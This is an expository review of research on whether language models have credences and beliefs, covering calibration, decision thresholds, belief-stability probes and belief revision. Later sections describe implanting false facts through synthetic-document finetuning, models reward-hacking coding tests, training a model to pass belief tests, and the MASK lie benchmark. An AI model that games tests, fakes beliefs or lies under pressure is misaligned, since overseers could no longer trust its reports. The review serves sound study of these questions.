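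If the stated probability is the model's credence, it should reflect all the model's information about whether the patient is ill. But among patients given a stated probability of 30%, those the model diagnoses as ill might turn out to be ill 40% of the time, and those it rules out only 20% of the time. The choices would then contain information that the stated probabilities left out. The choices added such information in all 16 combinations of model and task. Adding the choice to the stated probability reduced the error in predicting who was ill by about 15% on average for Llama 4 Scout, and by 5% to 6% for the other three models. Some reductions were much larger than these averages, such as 22% for DeepSeek-R1 on heart disease.

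A model could fail this test just because its reports are imprecise. If it has credences of 0.23 and 0.27 that two patients are ill but reports both as 25%, its choices may still reflect the difference. Smolin and Wilder allow for this by using the hidden number instead of the stated one, and they found little extra information in the choices of highly capable models. Their test is easier to pass, though, because they infer the hidden number partly from the same choices.

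Yamin and colleagues also checked whether the choices moved in a consistent direction as the stated probability rose. They clearly did in nine of the 16 combinations and clearly didn't in one, Llama 4 Scout's decisions about children with fever. In the other six, the results were compatible with choices that rise or stay level.

If a model passed both tests, its choices would match those that a roughly rational agent with the credences it reported might make. Yamin and colleagues say that passing is closer to failing to disprove the reports than to proving them, and that a sophisticated enough deceiver could also pass.

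Models' choices can also diverge from their confidence when mistakes are penalised or when they are given irrelevant information. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) concludes that models can often express their uncertainty accurately but keep answering as if mistakes hardly mattered, even when the penalties are severe. Such a model might answer more often when it is more confident, but its threshold for answering stays too low. By contrast, *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) finds that models are overconfident but make roughly rational decisions given the confidence they state.

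Aggarwal (2026), in *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, asked 12 leading models to predict a market's direction when nobody could have known it. The models committed to a prediction 6.5% of the time when they saw only the question and 54.0% of the time when they also saw the most market data. Made-up data had almost the same effect as real data. If a professional-looking display is enough to make a model commit, we can't infer from its commitment that it has become more confident for a good reason.

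### Changing confidence from the inside

An elicited probability can predict a model's choice without causing it. Kumaran and colleagues tried to show that confidence is a cause. In the first two phases of their experiment, models answered 1,000 questions, first without an option to decline and then with one. In the third, the researchers altered one model's internal activity while it chose, and in the fourth they told the models how confident they had to be to answer.

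In the second phase, GPT-4o declined 56.6% of the questions. Its confidence in the first phase predicted which questions it declined. The effect of confidence was about ten times as large as that of the question's difficulty, its wording or how easily relevant information could be found. GPT-4o was as likely to answer as to decline when its confidence was about 77%.

In the third phase, Kumaran and colleagues compared the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B on 25 questions where it strongly preferred an answer to declining and 25 where the preference was weak. They then added the average difference to the model's activity, or subtracted it, while the model worked on 500 other questions. Without this adjustment, the model declined 28.2% of the time. The largest push towards low confidence raised the rate to 66.5%, and the largest push towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%. Kumaran and colleagues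 attribute about 67% of the effect to changes in confidence and 26% to changes in how the model turned confidence into a choice.

This is good evidence that the activity controls whether the model declines, but weaker evidence that it represents how likely an answer is to be right. The researchers found the activity by comparing the model's preference for answering with its preference for declining, because they wanted the signal that the model uses when it can decline. The activity could therefore be only a signal to decline. Their measure of changes in confidence also includes the probability of the token for declining, which is very close to the outcome they wanted to explain. Repeating the experiment with activity from the first phase, when the model couldn't decline, would make the signal easier to interpret.

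In the fourth phase, models declined more often when the researchers demanded more confidence, but they didn't follow the instructions exactly. For GPT-4o, the instructed threshold at which it was equally likely to answer or decline was roughly

1.80 × confidence − 97.6,

with both measured in percentage points. At 80% confidence this gives about 46%. GPT-4o therefore declined about half the time when it had to be only 46% confident and its token probability was 80%. DeepSeek's weight on confidence was 1.05, close to the ideal of 1, and Gemma's was 0.66. Gemma rarely declined until the researchers reworded the instructions.

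Stated confidence and token probabilities each helped predict when a model would decline, even after controlling for the other. The two correlated only weakly, at about 0.3 to 0.4, and probes could read both from Gemma's activity just before it answered. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that each partly reflects a richer internal state. If they are right, neither number is the model's credence, although both help predict what it will do.

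Stated confidence was also worse than token probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) reports a similar result. On a set of factual questions, GPT-4o's stated probabilities predicted whether its answer was right with an AUROC of 0.60, and whether it would answer at all with an AUROC of 0.82. For Qwen 3 235B, the figures were 0.62 and 0.90. The pattern isn't universal, since Gemma 3 27B's numerical reports predicted neither on a harder test. But for some models, a stated 80% may be better evidence that the model will answer than that its answer is right.

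### Stated reasons

A model might state a useful probability and still be wrong about why it made its choice. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) had models choose between two options, such as two drugs rated low, medium or high on efficacy, safety, durability and ease of adherence. Each option was better than the other on at least one attribute. The models also said which attribute mattered most to their choice.

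Freedman and Toni used the choices to estimate how much weight each model gave to each attribute:

ln(chance of A ÷ chance of B) = *β*₀ + sum of (weight × A's advantage on the attribute).

These weights predicted 80.4% of the choices on new problems. The model named the attribute that contributed most to the predicted choice only 61.0% of the time. In some of the mismatches, two attributes mattered almost equally.

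The researchers looked at 314 cases in which the model's stated reason differed from the one they had inferred from its past choices. Removing the inferred attribute from the descriptions changed the choice in 59.2% of these cases, while removing the stated one changed it in 36.0%. The models' explanations were therefore less reliable than a simple formula at identifying which attribute affected the choice. Models may find probabilities easier to report than reasons, but this result is a good argument for checking both against behaviour.

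### From predicted choices to credence and belief

On an interpretationist account, a system has credences if its behaviour can be reliably predicted by treating it as having them. Smolin and Wilder's results then support attributing credences to strong models, at least in tasks like theirs. Wilder adds in an essay that the predictions must also rely on what a reasonably rational agent would believe and do, because any behaviour would make sense if we attributed strange enough beliefs and desires to the system. The requirement that choices rise with *z* is a modest version of this standard.

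The results are weaker evidence of belief on other accounts. A dispositionalist would want a wider pattern than single decisions about yes-or-no unknowns. A representationalist would want to find the state inside the model. Kumaran and colleagues' experiment comes closest to that, but it concerns confidence in an answer and may have found only a signal to decline. The model might also be like Lennertz's Amy, whose choices might follow a number that she merely accepts for the time being. Smolin and Wilder's prompts ask the model to reason before it responds, so it could write down a rough estimate, compare it with the threshold and choose accordingly, without otherwise being committed to the estimate.

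Even if *z* is a credence, it isn't an all-or-nothing belief. The same model answers yes at 5%, 10%, 20% or 33.3%, depending on its instructions, and a doctor who screens a patient with a 10% risk of kidney disease needn't believe the patient has it. Weak beliefs can't be identified from bets either. According to Holguín, someone who thinks A will win would accept the same bets as someone who has the same credences but no opinion about who will win.

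Belief in Ross and Schroeder's sense might be easier to detect, because someone who takes a claim for granted stops weighing the small chance that it is false. A model with such a belief might make the same choice whether *z* was 0.97 or 0.999, even when the difference should matter. Smolin and Wilder's experiment wasn't designed to find this. In all twelve decisions that came with a threshold, a bet or a cost, the right choice changed at a probability of one third or less.

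## Whether a probability shows how firmly a belief is held

Someone who takes a claim for granted should go on doing so when they learn something irrelevant, or when somebody merely sounds doubtful. A single probability doesn't show whether they will. Suppose one coin has landed heads once in two tosses and another has landed heads 20 times in 40. If every bias was equally likely to begin with, the probability of heads on the next toss, after *k* heads in *n* tosses, is

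(*k* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2),

which is 0.5 for both coins. If each coin then lands heads, the probability rises to 0.6 for the first but only to 0.51 for the second.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, use these coins to separate what a belief predicts from its *weight*, the number of new observations it is worth. They told models the results of some tosses, added 16 new ones with a different share of heads, and measured how much the old and new shares each affected the model's estimate:

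weight = number of new tosses × (effect of old share ÷ effect of new share).

For an ideal reasoner with 64 old tosses, the effects are 64/82 and 16/82 (the starting assumption counts as two more tosses), so the weight is 16 × 4 = 64. The weight should be the same whether the old results come as a list of heads and tails or as two totals. But across nine open models, it ranged from 20 to 53 for a list and from 9 to 151 for totals. The largest model, with 397 billion parameters, was no closer to 64 than the smallest. When models first wrote out the totals as part of their reasoning, the weight was between 58 and 67 in either form.

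Li and colleagues conclude that these models keep an answer but not the evidence for it, and work out how strongly it is supported by rereading the text in their context. If so, we can learn little from a model's probability about how it will respond to new evidence. But a model has no such text to reread for most of what it learned in training, such as which country Oslo is in, so researchers need another way to measure how firmly it holds those beliefs.

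### Whether a belief survives the model's other beliefs

A model might find "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" equally likely but not have ruled out that Oslo is in Sweden. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, use this example to explain why one of two equally probable beliefs might be more fragile. On Leitgeb's stability theory, a belief must stay above the threshold whatever the believer learns, as long as they don't already disbelieve it. Dies and her co-authors turn this all-or-nothing condition into a score between 0 and 1, which they calculate in five steps:

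1. A probe reads the model's internal activity for each statement and gives probabilities to three labels, "true", "false" and "neither". The training examples for "neither" concern invented things, such as a city called Norminsk in a country called Jamoates.
2. If "true" is the most probable label, the statement counts as a belief. If "false" is, it counts as a disbelief, and if "neither" is, the model counts as suspending judgement.
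3. The threshold is the lowest probability of "true" that any of the beliefs has.
4. For each belief *P*, and every other statement *x* that the model doesn't disbelieve, a second probe reads the probability that "Given *x*, *P*" is true.
5. The belief's *graded stability* is the share of these statements *x* for which that probability is above the threshold.

In an invented example, there are six statements that a model doesn't disbelieve, so each belief is tested by taking the other five as given. The threshold is 0.5, and both beliefs in the table have a probability of 0.9 before anything is taken as given.

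| Statement taken as given | Oslo is in Norway | Paris is in France |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | 0.91 | – |
| Oslo is in Norway | – | 0.91 |
| Bergen is in Norway | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Surat is in India | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Norminsk is in Jamoates | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Oslo is in Sweden | 0.15 | 0.88 |
| **Graded stability** | **4/5 = 0.8** | **5/5 = 1** |

The belief about Oslo fails Leitgeb's condition because of one statement, but its graded stability is still 0.8. Graded stability also depends on the threshold. With a threshold of 0.65, the belief would fail for Norminsk too, and its graded stability would drop to 0.6.

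Dies and colleagues applied the method to 12 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, using statements about the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the meanings of words. They tested each model's 600 to 720 beliefs in each domain against 1,000 to 1,600 other statements. Beliefs about cities were the most stable, with a typical average of 0.88, compared with 0.71 for medicines and 0.74 for words. Larger models didn't consistently have more stable beliefs.

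The researchers then checked how well a belief's probability predicted its stability. For the median model, a curve based on probability alone accounted for 46% of the variation in stability for cities, 39% for medicines and 47% for words. Some of the remaining variation was systematic, because the same statements tended to be unusually stable or fragile across different models. This agreement was modest, with median correlations of 0.23 to 0.31, and some of it could come from using the same statements and kind of probe on every model.

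### What the stability score measures

Most of the statements in these tests are unrelated. Learning that Surat is in India shouldn't change anyone's confidence that Paris is in France, so nearly all of a coherent thinker's beliefs about cities should have a stability close to 1. When a model's belief scores lower, this may be because the probe's output for a statement changes when another sentence comes before it. In 68% to 97% of pairs, depending on the model and domain, adding "Given *x*" gave the label "neither" more probability than the rules of probability allow.

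The second probe's training adds to this doubt. If *x* was false, the training label was "neither", and otherwise it was *P*'s own label (true, false or neither). So "Given that Oslo is in Sweden, Oslo is in Norway" and "Given that Lyon is in Spain, Oslo is in Norway" would both be labelled "neither", although only the first condition conflicts with the claim about Norway. This training did not teach the probe to detect when one claim is evidence against another, which is what Leitgeb's condition is about. The score may still measure a real kind of fragility, but it could be fragility to distraction rather than to evidence.

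Dies and colleagues discuss several limits of their work. They advise against comparing scores from different methods, because a second way of estimating the conditional probabilities ranked beliefs similarly but put most scores close to 1. One of two alternative probes gave much less consistent results. They treat the probes' outputs as estimates of how strongly a model's internal activity supports a statement, and don't claim that these are the model's credences. They also gave every conditioning statement equal weight and used simple factual claims, which real conversations may not resemble. They don't think developers should try to make beliefs as stable as possible, because a false belief that no evidence could change would be perfectly stable.

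### Beliefs with a probability below one half

The threshold was below 0.5 in 20 of the 36 combinations of model and domain. The lowest was 0.357, for one model's beliefs about medicines. This might look like evidence that models believe things they think are improbable, as Holguín says people can.

The method better explains the low threshold for belief. With three labels instead of two, the most probable label can have a probability as low as one third rather than one half, so a statement with 0.36 for "true", 0.32 for "false" and 0.32 for "neither" counts as a belief. The threshold is also the lowest value among more than 600 beliefs, so a single borderline statement can set it. Dies and colleagues describe the threshold as specific to the model, domain and probe, not as a general standard for belief.

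These cases also differ from being 40% confident that A will win, because someone with that confidence thinks A is more likely to lose. In the three-label example, "true" is more probable than "false", and if we leave out "neither", the statement has a probability of 0.36 ÷ 0.68, or about 53%. Every statement that the probe counts as a belief has a probability above 50% when calculated this way, because "true" has to be more probable than "false" for the statement to count.

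### Asking a model whether it is sure

To find out whether the score predicts anything about behaviour, Dies and colleagues paired beliefs that had almost the same probability but different stability. The model first judged each statement true or false. The researchers then challenged its answer three times, with remarks such as "I'm not convinced", and recorded the token probability of its original answer after each one. They measured *movement*, the average size of the changes. If the probability went from 0.95 to 0.80, then 0.85, then 0.70, the movement would be

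(0.15 + 0.05 + 0.15) ÷ 3 ≈ 0.12.

The less stable beliefs moved more on average in 30 of the 36 combinations. The differences were small, with medians of 1.1 percentage points for cities, 2.6 for medicines and 2.2 for words. The 95% confidence interval for the difference included zero in 24 combinations, was entirely above zero in 11 and was entirely below zero in one.

Movement includes increases in the probability of the original answer, so a belief can move without being given up. The researchers matched pairs of beliefs on the probe's probability but tracked token probabilities, so one belief in a pair might have started at a token probability of 0.99 and the other at 0.80. Some of the extra movement might come from lower initial confidence in the answer. Matching the pairs on both probabilities would show whether stability adds anything beyond initial confidence. The experiment supports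 the claim that beliefs with the same measured probability can respond differently to pressure, but it is weaker evidence that the stability score explains why.

### Facts that researchers implant

Researchers can also make a model accept a false claim and then see how hard it is to dislodge. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, implanted 24 false claims, one at a time, in a model with 70 billion parameters. Some were plausible, such as a golfer turning down a move to a new league. Others contradicted basic science, such as gravity weakening with the cube of distance. They compared three methods:

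- *Prompting*: they told the model the claim in the most convincing of 20 prompts.
- *Mechanistic editing*: they directly changed the parts of the network associated with the fact.
- *Synthetic document finetuning*: they trained the model further on 40,000 generated documents that treated the claim as true, such as news articles and textbook passages, mixed with ordinary web text.

They then tested what they call the *depth* of the belief. One set of tests checked whether the model used the claim when nobody mentioned it. A model that believed cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F might be asked to write code for a smart oven, or to estimate a bakery's maintenance costs, which depend on how fast its ovens wear out. In other tests, the researchers challenged the claim. They told the model that it had been trained on something false and should answer from first principles, asked it to find errors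 in a text containing the claim, or had another model argue against the claim over four turns. Finally, they used probes to check whether the model's internal activity for the claim resembled its activity for true statements.

Mechanistic editing did badly throughout. Prompted models used the claims in related tasks but often abandoned them under pressure. Models trained on documents used the claims and defended them, though this failed for many of the most implausible claims. The model with the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

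Probes of a model's internal activity can be misleading as a measure of how firmly it holds a belief. An ordinary truth probe classified most prompted claims and most claims implanted by training as true, although the prompted ones were much easier to dislodge. A stricter probe, trained to separate implanted falsehoods from true statements, detected most of the falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones implanted by training. Slocum and colleagues add that the model doesn't necessarily disbelieve the claims this probe flags, because the generated documents contained unusually many words expressing surprise, which the probe may have detected. They also didn't match the prompted and trained claims on probability, so prompted models may have abandoned their claims partly because they were less confident from the start.

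A belief can pass these tests of behaviour and still lack effects we would expect. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) studied models that learn to cheat on coding tests, which often makes them behave badly in other ways. Telling a model during this training that cheating is acceptable prevents the wider bad behaviour. They therefore trained a model on documents presenting cheating as acceptable, and it defended this view even in debate. But when it then learned to cheat, it scored 0.37 to 0.55 for bad behaviour, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had never seen the documents. Jose and Stastny think the documents failed because they had to override a link the model had already learned between cheating and misbehaving. Documents that created a new link did affect what the model learned later.

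Developers could also train a model to pass the tests. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained a small model to accept any claim placed in a marked part of its prompt, then rewarded it for acting on the claim without mentioning where it came from. On some tests, the model acted on new claims about as often as models trained on documents about those claims, but it gave them up more easily when a user pushed back. Sutradhar and Roger warn that training against a measure of belief makes the measure harder to trust. A model might learn to defend a claim without becoming any more convinced of it.

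### Telling a lie from a change of mind

If models give up some beliefs easily, it is harder to tell when they are lying. The MASK benchmark records a belief only if a model's three neutral answers agree with each other. For a yes-or-no proposition, they must also agree with its answers to two indirect questions. Another language model classifies each answer by the version of the proposition it supports. A phrase like "some people say" doesn't count as supporting either version. Ren and colleagues labelled 150 examples by hand, and the automatic procedure matched their labels in 86.4% of them.

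To detect lies, Ren and colleagues compare a model's belief with what it asserts under pressure, for example when it has to write a press statement for a company with something to hide. This assumes that the model still holds the belief under pressure. They recognise the problem and leave out prompts that claim new evidence, since these might change the belief. But the models that Dies and her co-authors tested became more or less confident after remarks that contained no evidence. Five consistent answers in a neutral setting show that a belief stays the same when the question is reworded, but it may still change under pressure.

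A follow-up test helps show whether a model changed its mind under pressure. After GPT-4o had answered, Ren and colleagues removed the pressure, for instance by taking the model out of the role it was playing, and asked whether its statement had been true. Where the benchmark had judged the statement clearly a lie or clearly honest, GPT-4o's replies agreed with that verdict 83.6% of the time. If a model returns to its original view as soon as the pressure stops, it probably didn't change its mind. It could have changed its mind twice, but that is a less natural explanation.

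The benchmark also checks only one proposition per conversation, but *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that models often lie about something else. In one example, the benchmark checks only whether a church's staff know about rodents in the building, so it would miss any other lie. A judge that read whole conversations often found lies in ones the benchmark had labelled honest.

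### How firmly the contest model believes

In the four-way contest, the model's credences are 0.4 for A, 0.3 for B, 0.2 for C and 0.1 for D. With a threshold just above one half, it believes of each contestant that they will lose. We can calculate how stable each belief is by assuming the other three, one at a time. If B loses, for example, A's chance of winning rises to 0.4 ÷ 0.7, or 0.57, so the probability that A will lose falls to 0.43.

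| Belief | On its own | If A loses | If B loses | If C loses | If D loses | Graded stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A will lose | 0.60 | – | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 1/3 |
| B will lose | 0.70 | 0.50 | – | 0.63 | 0.67 | 2/3 |
| C will lose | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.71 | – | 0.78 | 1 |
| D will lose | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.88 | – | 1 |

The statements that C will lose and that D will lose both get a perfect score, but on Leitgeb's theory the model believes only that D will lose. The difference appears when we assume two statements at once. If A and B both lose, the probability that C will lose is only 0.33, while the probability that D will lose is 0.67. A score that considers one statement at a time, like the one Dies and colleagues use, would not show this difference.

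Now suppose the model learns that B has withdrawn. The chances of A, C and D become about 57%, 29% and 14%.

| Rule for belief | Belief about A before | Belief about A after B withdraws |
|---|---|---|
| Credence above one half | A will lose | A will win |
| Best guess about who will win | A will win | A will win |
| Stability, with a threshold of one half | None | A will win |

Under the threshold rule, the model already believed that B would lose, yet learning that B lost reverses its opinion of A. Leitgeb's theory avoids this by not counting the original opinion as a belief. That may be too strict, and *Belief Revision from Probability* (2023) rejects the idea that rational beliefs need anything like this stability.

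The best guess stays the same, as it would if C or D withdrew, because removing a rival can't stop A from being the favourite. But other evidence could still easily overturn it. B would become the favourite if the model received evidence that was more than 4/3 times as likely given a win for B as given a win for A.

Before B withdrew, the bookmaker's model told the customer that A would win. Under the threshold rule this was a lie, but under the best-guess rule it was not. It was not a lie under the stability rule either, because the model then had no belief about A to contradict, although the customer would have been just as misled.

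Ren and colleagues' procedure would find no belief only if an indirect question, such as "Who will win?", revealed the conflict between the model's "A" and its "No". If the indirect questions were instead "Is A more likely to lose than to win?" and "Would you bet on A at even money?", all five answers would be consistent. The benchmark would then record a belief that A will lose, and the model's statement to the customer would count as a lie.
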